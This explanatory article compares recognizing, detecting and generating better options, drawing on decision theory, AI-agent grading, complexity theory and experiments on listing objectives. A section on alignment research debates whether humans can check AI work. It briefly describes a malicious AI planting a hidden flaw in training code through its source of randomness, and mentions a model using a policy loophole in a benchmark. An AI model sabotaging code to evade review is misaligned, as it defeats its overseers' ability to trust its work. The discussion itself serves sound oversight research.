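# Recognizing versus generating better options in decision making

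## What it means to judge an option that was never considered

Reviewing a decision means judging whether someone chose well. Doctors review each other's cases, investment committees review analysts' recommendations, and software companies now review the work of AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions on its own. The reviewer usually sees the choice and perhaps the alternatives that the decision maker weighed, but the best option may not be among them. To judge the decision properly, the reviewer then has to work out that something better was available, and it is unclear how hard that is. A common belief, with roots in the theory of computation, is that judging an answer is easier than finding one, but this may not hold when the better answer was never proposed.

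### The three tasks

Suppose a traveller going to a meeting abroad cares only about travel time. She compares two flights, one that takes 14 hours door to door because of a long layover and one that takes 16, and books the first. She never thinks of the direct night train, which makes the same journey in 10 hours. An *option* is any course of action open to her, whether or not she thought of it, so the train is one of her options.

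Suppose a friend looks over the booking. If somebody mentions the night train and asks him whether it beats the flight, his task is *comparison*, which means judging a named option against the chosen one, and he can do it by checking two journey times. If he sees only the booking and has to say whether she missed something better, his task is *detection*. If he has to come up with the train himself, his task is *generation*, which means producing an option that nobody supplied. The obvious way to detect a better option is to think of the train and then compare it with the flight, which already involves generation, even though detection looks easier because it only requires a "yes".

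Psychologists who study memory make a related distinction between *recall*, which is retrieving an item from memory unaided, and *recognition*, which is identifying an item when it is shown. The friend may fail to recall that a night train runs on this route but recognize it immediately on a departures board. These terms only loosely match the three tasks. Comparison requires more than recognition, since a familiar train may still be slow. Generation can also go beyond recall, because people sometimes devise options they have never encountered.

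PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a reference page on patient safety, defines an error of *commission* as doing something wrong and an error of *omission* as failing to do the right thing. If the traveller copies down the wrong departure time, she commits an error of commission, and anyone who checks her notes against the timetable will find it. If she leaves out the train, she commits an error of omission, which the same check can miss because every figure in her notes may be correct.

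*Regret*, in decision theory, is a quantity and not a feeling: the value of the best available option minus the value of the chosen one. Here it is 4 hours. It splits into two parts:

regret = (best available − best considered) + (best considered − chosen)

The 14-hour flight gives 4 + 0, and the 16-hour flight would have given 4 + 2. A reviewer who works from her list of flights can see only the second part. The decision analyst Keeney (2021) similarly argues that the chosen alternative can be no better than the best one identified, and that the result often depends more on the quality of the alternatives than on the choice between them. Yet decision analysts have written far more about choosing. Colorni and Tsoukiàs, in *Designing alternatives in decision problems*, observe that most textbooks and articles start from "a given set" of alternatives, although practitioners know that someone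 has to construct the set, often several times.

The wording of a decision can determine which options are considered. "Decide which flight to book" excludes the train, which "decide how to get to the meeting" would include. Keeney describes a company whose expensive new product lost customers in a recession. The manager asked how to make the product more cheaply, and her team picked the cost cut that seemed best. Sales steadied for six months and then fell again, because loyal customers had noticed the drop in quality. Asking how to make the product more profitable would also have allowed for better quality, more advertising or even a higher price. A reviewer who accepted the manager's question and checked only the choice among cost cuts could have found nothing wrong with it.

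### Grading the decision and not its outcome

The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide for managers, treats judging a decision by its outcome as a bias. Poker players disparage it as "resulting", because the right play is the one most likely to win, and a play that wins 51% of the time still loses nearly half the time. If the traveller's train had broken down on the night she flew, her flight would have got there first, but the train would still have been the better booking on everything she could have known. So where outcomes are uncertain, the "value" in the definition of regret has to be expected value on the information available at the time, or regret would measure luck. Reviewers can also err in the other direction. Once the friend has heard about the train, he is likely to overestimate how easily she could have thought of it, a tendency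 known as *hindsight bias*.

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, distinguishes two ways a reviewer can judge choices without using their outcomes. The first compares the choices with an answer key, a record of what an informed judge would have chosen. Such keys are expensive to make and vary with the experts who make them. The second checks whether the choices are consistent with one another in the way a stated standard requires. Helzner's standard is subjective expected utility, under which the best option is the one with the highest total value after each consequence is weighted by how likely the decision maker thinks it is. He measures how closely someone follows this standard on a scale from zero, for random choices, to infinity, for always taking the top option.

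The second approach has the advantage of needing no answer key, but it can't detect omissions because it only scores choices from a menu. A traveller who always picks the fastest flight on her list meets the standard perfectly, even if she never considers taking a train. Checklists have a similar problem. *Defining Decision Quality*, a short teaching text, describes a good decision as a chain of six links, no stronger than the weakest, and one of the links is a good set of alternatives. That item belongs on the list, but the traveller could sincerely believe she had satisfied it without ever having thought of the train.

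The problem has become more pressing with AI agents. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) explains that developers now run agents too many times for people to grade every run, so they have a second language model read the record and decide whether the agent succeeded. Here, a *grader* is a person or model that scores someone else's decision or output. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, says a grader can look at the transcript, which is the full record of what the agent wrote and did, or at the outcome, which is the final state of the world it acted on. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but what counts is whether the reservation exists in the database, and a grader who checks the database will catch a false report. If the agent booked a slow flight and never thought of the train, however,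 the reservation will exist and the transcript will be accurate, but neither will mention the train.

Developers disagree about whether to grade an agent's output or the process that produced it. Anthropic advises grading the output, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. *DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite view for work on corporate deals, where two analysts can reach identical numbers even though one relied on false assumptions. Its graders therefore score output, workflow and judgment separately, against an average of 84 criteria per task, all written by finance professionals. For missed options, though, whether someone has already found the better option matters more than whether the grader looks at the output or the process. In one of the acquisition tasks, the buyer had the right to choose the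 closing date, and moving it lowered the required offer by $1.25 million. An expert who has spotted that saving can write it into the criteria, so the grader only has to check for it. Detecting the missed option is then close to comparing known options, but the expert has to generate the better one in advance.

Test designers miss options too. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking problem in a standard test, used a loophole in the policy to find a better solution for the customer, but this was scored as a failure because the designers hadn't anticipated it.

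### A two-step model of detection

The simple arithmetic model below shows how much the tasks could differ. It is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are not estimates but were invented to make the structure clear.

Suppose a grader must name a better option before judging that the decision maker missed it. The option has to come to mind, which happens with probability *g*, and then the grader has to recognize it as better than the chosen one, which happens with probability *r*. The grader therefore detects the missed option with probability *g* × *r*. If *g* is 0.4 and *r* is 0.9, that is 0.36. In a comparison, someone else supplies the better option, so the same grader with the same knowledge succeeds with probability 0.9.

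Graders also raise objections without grounds. The *false-alarm rate*, *f*, is the share of faultless cases that a grader flags as faulty: the traveller has booked the best journey there is, and the friend insists that she must have missed something. Let *f* be 0.05, and let a grader who has not found the better option guess at that same rate. The share of faulty decisions that the grader flags is then

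*gr* + (1 − *gr*) × *f* = 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.05 = 0.392

Memory researchers use equations of this form. In the simplest model described in *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition*, a witness shown a guilty suspect either detects that they have seen the face before or guesses. *Modelling Visual Change Detection and Identification under Free Viewing Conditions* applies the idea to spotting a change in a display of *N* items when the viewer can hold only *k* of them in memory. Here *k*/*N* replaces *gr*, and the rest of the formula is the same.

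The extra 0.032 comes from lucky flags. Out of 1,000 faulty decisions, the grader flags 392, including 32 without having a better option in mind. Asking the grader to name the better option shows which flags were lucky. False alarms make up a larger share of flags when few decisions miss a better option. If 50 decisions in 1,000 miss one, the grader flags about 20 of those and 47 or 48 of the 950 sound decisions, so about 70% of the flags are wrong.

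The model predicts that detection succeeds less often than comparison, by the factor *g*. It also predicts that generation is as hard as detection, because someone who has to propose a better option must also think of it and see that it is better. Both succeed with probability 0.36, so asking only for a yes or no saves no work. Detection is more likely to succeed than generation only when a clue shows that a better option exists without identifying it. For example, if the friend learns that a colleague left the same city at the same hour and arrived four hours earlier, he can say "yes" without knowing how the colleague travelled. If a reliable clue like that appeared in half of all cases, detection would rise to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.68, while generation would stay at 0.36 unless the clue also prompted the grader to search for the better option.

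Most clues that a decision maker missed a better option are inconclusive. Colorni and Tsoukiàs describe a client who is dissatisfied however the analyst sorts the alternatives. This suggests that the set is inadequate, but it doesn't prove that a better option exists, since the client may want something impossible. Keeney warns against taking the first acceptable solution, and a reviewer can often see that a decision maker did so. But the first solution is sometimes the best one, so a reviewer who flags every short search will raise false alarms.

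The value of *g* depends heavily on the setting. Keeney gives the example of a firm that needs 20,000 square feet of office space in Austin. An inventory of available buildings lists every alternative, so *g* is close to 1 for anyone who reads it. *g* can also change over time. PSNet notes that after researchers published a set of measures for preventing bloodstream infections from central lines (catheters placed in large veins), reviewers might have begun to judge all such infections preventable. The infections would have been the same, but the reviewers would have known of more that the staff could have done. A grader can also raise *g* by searching. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a kind of AI grader that runs its own checks, such as retrieving a document or inspecting files, and uses each result to decide what to check next or what verdict to give. Such a grader could open a railway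 timetable, but it would first have to choose to look at railways, and a grader with the same habits as the traveller may not.

A low *r* is the most serious of several things that would break the model. If the traveller also cared about sleep, delays and arriving presentable, the friend might hear of the night train and still misjudge it. If *r* is 0.5, he does no better than a coin toss, so telling him about the option doesn't help him. Comparison itself would then be hard, and a poor detection score would no longer be evidence of a failure of search. A high *r* can also mislead, because a grader who always prefers the newly named option to the chosen one will score perfectly as long as every new option is better.

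The two steps may also be linked, since people who often take night trains are more likely to think of one and better able to judge it. Multiplying the two averages would then understate how often detection succeeds. And the arithmetic assumes only one better option. If there were five, each with an independent 0.36 chance of being found and recognized, the grader would detect at least one with probability 1 − 0.64⁵, or about 0.89, almost as high as for comparison. A grader may therefore do well at detection when reviewing a careless decision that left many better options, but miss the one improvement that a careful decision maker overlooked.

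## What the theory of computation says about checking and finding

The two-step model predicts that detection is as hard as generation, but only because it assumes that a grader has to think of the better option first. Computer scientists have proved a similar result without that assumption. For a large family of problems, any reliable method of detecting missed options can be used to find the best option. For other problems, detection can be easier or harder than finding the best option, and researchers who hope to check the work of AI systems disagree about which kind of problem they face.

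### Certificates and the travelling salesman

A salesman has to visit each of *n* cities once and return home, and he wants the shortest tour. He can compare two tours by adding up the distances in each. Finding the shortest is much harder, because there are (*n* − 1)!/2 possible tours: 3 for four cities, 181,440 for ten and about 61 quadrillion for twenty. Some methods avoid trying them all, but nobody has found one that is fast on every large map.

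A method is "fast" here if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. The class *P* contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. The class *NP* contains those for which every "yes" has a *certificate*, a short piece of evidence that lets a checker confirm the answer in polynomial time. "Is there a tour shorter than 500 km?" is in NP because a tour of 480 km can serve as the certificate, and a checker can add up the lengths of its legs. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that NP is larger than P, so that some questions are easy to check with a certificate and hard to answer without one.

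The certificate is a tour that somebody supplies, so the belief that P and NP differ supports the view that comparing options is easier than generating them. A reviewer who has only the salesman's plan must instead decide whether a shorter tour exists. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz (1977), in *On the Complexity of Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, proved that this question is *NP-complete*. That means it is in NP and a computer can translate every other question in NP into it in polynomial time, so a fast method for answering it would give a fast method for answering all of them.

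Papadimitriou and Steiglitz's proof starts from a map on which roads join some pairs of towns, and a route along the roads that visits every town once but whose two ends are not joined by a road. They first showed that deciding whether the roads also allow a round trip that visits every town once is NP-complete, even when this route is given. They then set the distance between joined towns at 1 and between all others at 2. Closing the given route into a tour of all *n* towns gives a length of *n* + 1, since only the last leg has length 2. Any shorter tour must have length *n* and so must use only roads. Deciding whether the given tour is the shortest therefore settles whether the round trip exists.

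In the worst case, large misses are no easier to notice than small ones. If the distance between unjoined towns is 2 + *n* instead of 2, the given tour has length 2*n* + 1, which is 201 for 100 towns. That tour is either the best possible or more than twice as long as the best, which would be 100, and deciding which is still NP-complete.

On a small map, it is easy to detect that a tour isn't the shortest. If four cities are at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, a tour that uses two opposite sides and both diagonals has length 2 + 2√2, or about 4.83, while the perimeter has length 4. The diagonals cross, and on a flat map a tour that crosses itself is never the shortest. A tour that doesn't cross itself may still not be the shortest. If a fifth city is inside the square, 0.1 above the midpoint of the bottom side, a tour that visits it between the two top corners doesn't cross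 itself and has length 5.06, but a tour that visits it between the two bottom corners has length 4.02. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz (1976), in *Some Complexity Results for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, showed that the problem remains NP-complete for cities on a flat map.

Another natural way to review a tour is to try small changes. In *Some Examples of Difficult Traveling Salesman Problems*, Papadimitriou and Steiglitz (1978) constructed maps on which this fails badly. For 80 cities, their formula gives one best tour and about 186 million next-best tours, which can be made arbitrarily longer than the best one. Improving any of these next-best tours requires changing at least 30 of its 80 legs at once, so a reviewer who tried every change of up to 29 legs would find no improvement.

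A reviewer who finds a shorter tour can show it to prove that the original wasn't the shortest, but has no comparable evidence when they believe the original is the best. The class *coNP* contains the questions whose "no" answers have certificates, and "Is this tour the shortest?" is coNP-complete because it is the previous question with "yes" and "no" swapped. If every shortest tour had a short certificate proving it the shortest, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most computer scientists doubt. Particular maps can still have such a certificate. On the square, every tour has four legs and no leg is shorter than 1, so no tour can be shorter than the perimeter. That argument rarely works for larger maps, where even the best tour must include some long legs.

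### Turning a detector into a finder

Suppose someone had a detector that always determined correctly, for any map and tour, whether a shorter tour exists. That question is NP-complete, so they could translate other questions in NP into it, including "Is there a tour of length at most *L*?" They could then find the best tour in two stages.

The first stage finds the best length. If distances are whole numbers and the best length is between 0 and 10,000, halving the range with each question takes at most 14 questions. The second stage takes each road in turn, makes it too long to be part of a best tour, and asks whether a tour of the best length still exists. If it does, the road isn't needed and stays long. Otherwise, the road returns to its true length. The roads that have their true lengths at the end form a best tour. Twenty cities have 190 roads, so the whole procedure takes at most 204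 questions, compared with 61 quadrillion possible tours.

On the four-city square, the best length is 4 and there are six roads. We start with the two diagonals. Lengthening them still leaves the perimeter as a tour of length 4, so both stay long. If we then lengthen any side, every tour includes a long road, so we return each side to length 1. After six questions, one for each road, only the four sides have their original length.

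For problems like this, a fast and reliable detector can exist only if a fast way to generate the best option exists too. But "about equally hard" is a loose standard, because answering 204 questions takes much more work than answering one. The argument also requires a detector that answers correctly about altered maps, so it doesn't apply to a grader who does well only on real cases, perhaps because bad plans tend to look careless.

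### Exceptions in both directions

In some problems, a reviewer can cheaply confirm that nothing better was missed. Consider a workshop that makes *x* tables and *y* chairs a day, in fractions if it likes. A table earns 3 and a chair earns 2. The workshop can make 4 items in total and sell at most 2 tables:

maximize 3*x* + 2*y*, where *x* + *y* ≤ 4, *x* ≤ 2, and *x* and *y* are at least 0

The manager chooses 2 tables and 2 chairs, which earn 10. To show that no plan earns more, multiply the first limit by 2 and the second by 1, and add the results:

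2*x* + 2*y* ≤ 8
*x* ≤ 2
3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 10

The multipliers 2 and 1 are called a *dual solution*. They bound the value of every possible plan, including those nobody wrote down, and a reviewer can check them without searching. Problems like this one, whose objective and limits are all weighted sums, are called *linear programs*. Whenever a linear program has a best solution, some set of multipliers proves that it is best, and a computer can find both in polynomial time. But the proof covers only the options in the model. If the workshop could have rented a second room and made 6 items a day, the multipliers would still be valid for the stated limits, and the reviewer would approve the wrong plan.

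The opposite exception is knowing that something was missed without being able to name it. Among 367 people, at least two share a birthday, so anyone who looks for a pair and reports none has overlooked one. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) describes a computational version, in which a circuit turns strings of *n* bits into strings of *n* − 1 bits. There are twice as many possible inputs as outputs, so at least two inputs must give the same output. Detecting that a pair was missed therefore takes no computation, and checking a named pair takes only two runs of the circuit, but no fast general method for generating a pair is known, and one may not exist.

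The game of Chomp has the same feature. Two players share a rectangular chocolate bar whose top-right square is poisoned. They take turns choosing a square and eating it along with everything remaining below and to the left of it. Whoever eats the poison loses. The first player can always win. If she begins by eating only the bottom-left square, either that move wins or her opponent has a winning reply. In the second case, she could have made the reply herself as her first move, because it would also have eaten the bottom-left square and left the same position.

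On a two-by-two bar, the winning first move is the bottom-left square. For bigger bars, the proof still shows that a winning move exists but doesn't identify it. If the first player loses, a reviewer knows that she went wrong somewhere but may have no idea where. This is one of the few settings where an outcome is a fair guide to the decisions behind it, because the game involves no luck or hidden information.

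Bodwin and Grossman show how hard it is to find a winning first move in a wider class of games that includes Chomp. In these games, players take pieces from a partly ordered set, and taking a piece also removes all the lower ones. If one piece is added below all the others, a player can start by taking only that piece. The opponent then moves first in the original game, so this choice wins only if the original game is lost for whoever moves first. Finding a winning first move in the new game therefore reveals who wins the original. Working out who wins the original is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Their proof doesn't settle how hard Chomp itself is.

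In some games, even comparing options is hard. Two tours can be compared by adding up their lengths, but the value of a chess move depends on every reply, every answer to that reply, and so on. For chess generalized to boards of any size, the time needed to decide who wins from a given position grows exponentially with board size in the worst case. A reviewer who is told which move to consider therefore still has to do most of the work of evaluating it. Bodwin and Grossman point out that, in the games they study, there is generally no short certificate that a move is best. In the two-step model, both *r* and *g* are low.

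### The dispute among alignment researchers

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. Many hope AI systems will do much of that research while people check it, a plan that depends on checking being easier than doing the work. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, defended that assumption in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He calls "evaluation is easier than generation" a very general principle. He supports it with the belief that P and NP differ and with everyday examples: sports fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and companies judge their employees in far less time than the employees spend working.

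Leike's most detailed example is NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to produce and about 12 hours in total to review, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. However, even two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, and they were judging finished papers, so they didn't have to say whether the authors had overlooked a better experiment.

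He has another argument that doesn't rely on such figures. If good alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again. This would be a problem even for research done entirely by humans.

Leike also gives exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is yours. A malicious AI system might plant a flaw in training code by controlling the code's source of randomness, and a reviewer who didn't know the trick would miss it. And if code is too dangerous to run, rewriting it may be easier than finding what is hidden in it.

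In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth argues that checking a solution is not always easier than finding one. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so an intuition drawn from NP covers only those problems. His counterexample is the task of producing a program that eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop.

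One critic replies in the comments that this matters little in practice, because a customer who receives an incomprehensible program can send it back and ask for one that obviously stops. Another example in the discussion shows why that might work. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but confirming that a number is the product of two primes can be very hard unless the person who made it also provides the primes, which a customer can insist on. Leike likewise suggests rejecting code that depends on a claim the AI system can't support, while accepting that this may mean using less efficient code.

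Demanding a certificate, or checkable proof, works less well for ruling out missed options. A programmer can be asked to prove that a program stops, but a traveller usually can't prove that no better journey exists. Linear programs are unusual in allowing a proof that no better solution exists.

The critic's best point is that it is extremely hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one, if necessary by carrying out the attack. In the terms used here, detection is hard and comparison is easy. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike proposes using this difference by having a second language model point out possible bugs, so that the human reviewer only has to judge whether each one is real. A reviewer of decisions could use an assistant that proposes alternatives in the same way. But the assistant would still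 have to think of the right one, and a reviewer who has rejected ten bad suggestions hasn't shown that there is no good one. Another commenter likewise objects that fixing each software problem an AI system reports never establishes that none are left.

Wentworth put his case more practically in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), which contrasts his views with those of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. He says that if he researched almost any object in his house in depth, he would find flaws he would have paid to avoid. One of his examples is an earlier debate about portable air conditioners. He can't easily notice the flaws because he doesn't know what to pay attention to. For example, he might get a sore neck from the position of his screen without connecting the two. In the comments he adds that checking the easy properties isn't enough if a single necessary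 property is hard to check.

Some commenters on the same post object that he has changed the claim from "checking is easier than making" to "checking is easy." A person can tell that a water bottle doesn't leak without knowing how to make one, and the bottle's hidden flaws would count against the first claim only if making a better bottle were easier than noticing them. One commenter also says he describes Christiano's view inaccurately.

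The critics are right about deciding whether to buy a water bottle. But a watertight bottle may be a poor choice if the shop next door sells a better one, and pouring water into it won't reveal that. Wentworth's examples are more relevant to judging missed options, but they are weak evidence because he doesn't report how many objects he investigated or what he found. One commenter reports the opposite experience, that research into popular products mostly turns up good features that weren't obvious.

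More recent work focuses more on which tasks are easy to check. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal proofs. Leike, now at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that his team made little progress in 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks". He still expects people to be able to understand the work of an AI researcher at about human level, since it would be in their own field. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), are less confident. They define fuzzy tasks as those with no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, and argue that research involving many such tasks will contain errors that nobody detects, even if the AI systems aren't trying to deceive anyone. Readers could understand every line of a report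 and still miss an error that they are all prone to make. These arguments don't measure how much better models are at checking than at finding, which takes experiments.

### From worst cases to ordinary decisions

If P and NP differ, no method can solve every large case of an NP-complete problem quickly. But a particular case may still be easy, and so may most cases. The traveller had perhaps a dozen reasonable ways to reach her meeting, and a computer could have compared them instantly. She overlooked the night train because she searched only for flights, not because comparing the options was computationally hard.

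Real problems also have structure that the worst cases lack. On a real map, going from one city to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz note that when distances obey this rule, a polynomial-time method can find a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. A reviewer could run that method and compare its tour with the salesman's. If the salesman's tour is more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest, the reviewer's will be shorter, which proves that the salesman missed a better one. Misses this large are therefore always easy to detect, but smaller ones may not be.

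In other respects, ordinary decisions can be harder than the theory suggests. The distances on the salesman's map are given, and everyone agrees that shorter is better. Wentworth gives the example of choosing the best refrigerator according to his own long-term values, which he couldn't write down precisely enough for a computer to check. A commenter replies that this isn't a computational problem until someone specifies what "best" means. If someone did, scoring the fridges in a shop would be quick. The difficulty is knowing what to value and which facts matter, and complexity theory takes both as given.

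The theory also usually assumes that the person who chooses and the person who checks have the same information and ability. In practice, a reviewer may know about a train that the traveller had never heard of, which makes it easier for him to detect a better option than it was for her to generate one. Or the two may have learned from the same guidebook and miss the same options.

Finally, the best option in theory may be one that nobody could have found. Bodwin and Grossman describe a game in which, roughly, the first player presents a lock and the second player wins by producing a key that opens it. If he can't, the first player must produce a key herself or lose. In theory the second player can always win, because either a key exists and he can name it, or none exists and she can't open the lock either. But if she chooses a key at random and builds the lock around it, then under standard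 assumptions in cryptography he has no feasible way to find a key, and he loses. His regret, measured against the best available move, is the whole value of the game, but a reviewer could not fairly blame him.

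## Experiments on what people list and what they later recognize

Psychologists study oversights like the traveller's by asking people to list what they want from a decision, or what they could do about a problem, and then comparing each person's list with a longer one. People typically leave out about half of the considerations they accept as relevant once they see them, and an even larger share of the good courses of action. These results are strong evidence that recognizing is easier than listing, but weaker evidence about whether people notice that their lists are incomplete, because few experimenters asked them if anything was missing.

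### Recall, recognition and hunches

According to an older theory of memory, people recall things in two steps. They generate candidates and then recognize the right one. Someone trying to remember the name of a colleague's dog might run through common dog names until one sounds right. This theory has the same form as the two-step model of detection. The theory implies that people can recognize anything they can recall, because recognition is one of the steps.

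In *Encoding Specificity and Retrieval Processes in Episodic Memory*, Tulving and Thomson (1973) found an exception, in which people failed to recognize words that they could later recall. Subjects studied pairs of loosely related words, such as "glue" and "chair", to remember the second word of each pair. They then saw a word closely related to the second one, such as "table", and wrote down whatever it brought to mind. Many wrote "chair". When asked which of the words they had written came from the study list, they identified only about a quarter of those that did. Yet when they saw the first word of each pair again, they recalled more than 60% of the second words.

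Recognition therefore depends on the cues around an item, so *r* in the two-step model can vary with context even for the same grader. For example, a friend who reads "night train" in an article about romantic holidays may not connect it with a business trip.

*Intuition in the Context of Discovery* (Bowers, Regehr and colleagues, 1990) tested whether people can sense that an answer exists without finding it. Subjects saw two sets of three words. In one set, such as "playing", "credit" and "report", all three words go with a fourth (here, "card"). The other set had no such solution. Subjects who couldn't solve the puzzle still picked the solvable set about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They would get that score if they sensed which set was solvable in one case out of five and guessed in the rest.

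The subjects detected a solution without generating it, which the two-step model allows only when there is a clue. The clue was probably a faint association shared by the three words. The effect is small, though, and the subjects knew that exactly one of the two sets had a solution, while someone reviewing a decision has no guarantee that a better option exists.

Checking an idea also seems faster than searching for one. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) reviews six years of experiments at the University of Oklahoma. In one experiment, people tried to identify an animal from several clues. An extra clue took them less time to process when they were checking a given animal than when they were searching their memory for one.

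### Listing objectives

*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) provides the clearest comparison of listing with recognizing. An objective is something a person wants a decision to achieve, such as keeping down the cost of a holiday. Participants first listed every objective that mattered to them in a decision they knew well. They then read a master list of about 30 objectives and ticked the relevant ones. Next, they marked each ticked objective that matched one they had listed. These counted as "self-generated", and the other ticked objectives counted as "recognized". Finally, participants ranked or rated the importance of the objectives they had ticked.

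| Study | Decision | Participants | Self-generated | Recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choosing an MBA program | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| 2 | Choosing an MBA program | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| 3 | Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In each study, participants left out more than half of the objectives they later called relevant. The difference between the last two columns is statistically significant only in the first study, but the main result doesn't depend on which number is larger, since leaving out 40% would also be a serious failure.

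Many of the forgotten objectives were important. In the first study, participants ranked their top ten objectives right after mapping. On average, they had recognized four of the ten but not listed them. 71% of participants had left at least one of their top five off their own list, but only 10% had left off the one they ranked first.

Bond and colleagues worried that this ranking was biased. People might rank their own ideas highly to seem competent, or overrate the others after noticing how many they had missed. So in the second study, participants only circled their top ten objectives. They received those ten by e-mail to rank about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which were their own. This time, 35% had failed to list the objective they ranked first. Recognized objectives had an average rank of 5.8 and self-generated ones 5.1, where 1 is the most important.

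That comparison makes the forgotten objectives look more important than they were, because it covers only those in the top ten. Participants recognized 7.7 objectives on average, and only 3.8 of these reached the top ten. Participants also chose their top ten before the delay, when they could still remember which objectives were their own. The third study avoids both problems. About five days after ticking, participants rated every objective they had ticked on a scale from 1 to 9. Recognized objectives averaged 6.8 and self-generated ones 7.4. A bogus objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees, averaged 2.9, so participants weren't rating everything highly.

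Another possible explanation is that participants put little effort into their lists. If so, those who listed the fewest objectives should have recognized the most, but in the first study the correlation between the two numbers was slightly positive (0.18) and not significant. This test isn't decisive, since people who list many objectives may also tick many when shown a list. The third study is better evidence because its participants were choosing an internship at the time. They had a week to think, a reminder during the week and encouragement to consult other people, but still missed more than half of their objectives.

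Participants may also have ticked extra objectives to appear thorough. Bond and colleagues reply that the responses were anonymous and that people wouldn't give high ratings to objectives they had ticked only for show. But the master lists contained only plausible objectives, and the bogus objective appeared only at the rating stage, so the studies didn't measure how often people tick objectives that don't matter to them. Someone who reads "is challenging" in a list of reasons to choose an internship may sincerely agree, and feel they had always thought so, even though it would have played no part in their choice.

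Lenient mapping had the opposite effect. It made the lists look more complete than they were by counting objectives that people had never listed. For example, one participant had listed a multicultural group of coworkers as an objective and matched it to "provides opportunities to interact with senior managers".

Ticking an objective is also easier than comparing two options, because the person only has to agree that the objective matters. Bond and colleagues acknowledge having no direct evidence that incomplete lists led to worse decisions. For example, a student who forgot about location might still choose the same school after remembering to consider location.

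Keeney had seen the same problem as a consultant. In 1995 he began helping the disc-drive maker Seagate set objectives for a new software company, which it was forming from about a dozen firms it had bought. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with questions about groups such as customers and shareholders, and sent each a written list to correct. Together they produced 39 objectives, but the average executive had mentioned only 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had mentioned more than half. The group agreed that the combined list described what the company wanted. But the executives didn't tick objectives on it individually, so the 36% isn't strictly comparable with the results of the experiments.

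In every case, the experimenters first had to write the longer list, which they did by brainstorming, talking to earlier students and, in the third study, reading what the participants had sent in. A person can easily recognize an objective because someone else has already generated it, and an objective that nobody thought of doesn't count as missing from anyone's list. Language models can now write such lists, and Simon and Siebert (2025) have studied the results.

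### Asking people to look again

In a follow-up, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) investigated why people miss objectives and what helps. They first asked students to list their objectives in choosing a poster, then showed them 36 possible objectives and asked why they had missed any. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, 49% said they had focused on too few aspects of the decision, and 36% said they hadn't thought hard enough.

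The 2008 data offer some support for the first answer. The researchers divided each master list into four categories and found that the objectives people listed themselves clustered in some of them. In one study, participants listed an average of 2.60 objectives from the category where they did best, compared with 1.84 expected from an even spread. They listed 0.58 from the category where they did worst, compared with an expected 1.36. Part of this pattern would arise by chance because the researchers identified each person's best and worst categories after counting.

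In the most informative experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship. The researchers then randomly divided them into six groups and gave each group a different request. One group only checked their lists for anything they had missed. The other five first read a warning that people usually list fewer than half of their significant objectives at the first attempt, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can find more without much effort.

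| Request | Objectives added | Share who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list, no warning | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, add any | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, add any, with four category headings | 3.56 | 81% |

The students who got no warning faced something close to a detection task, with their own work under review. Four out of five added nothing, although the earlier studies suggest that nearly all of them had left something out. The other groups' results show that most people could have found more if they had kept looking. Across all six groups, the new objectives were almost as important as the original ones, with average importance ratings of 7.23 and 7.28.

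In the two-step model, the warning is a clue that something is missing. It also prompted a search, which raised *g*. But it was reliable only because almost everyone's list was missing something. The researchers didn't give it to people whose lists were already complete, so the experiment can't show how many of those people would have added unnecessary objectives. Students asked for nine more objectives added more than students asked for three. This would be a concern in a reviewer, who may well list nine faults in a sound decision if told to find that many.

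A second attempt at a list seems to help more than hints given at the start. When 20 doctoral students returned to their lists of objectives for a dissertation topic, this time with category headings, they added an average of 4.5 objectives to the 7.25 they had listed on average before. In another experiment, MBA students who saw category headings from the start wrote longer lists than an unaided group, but later recognized just as many missed objectives as that group did.

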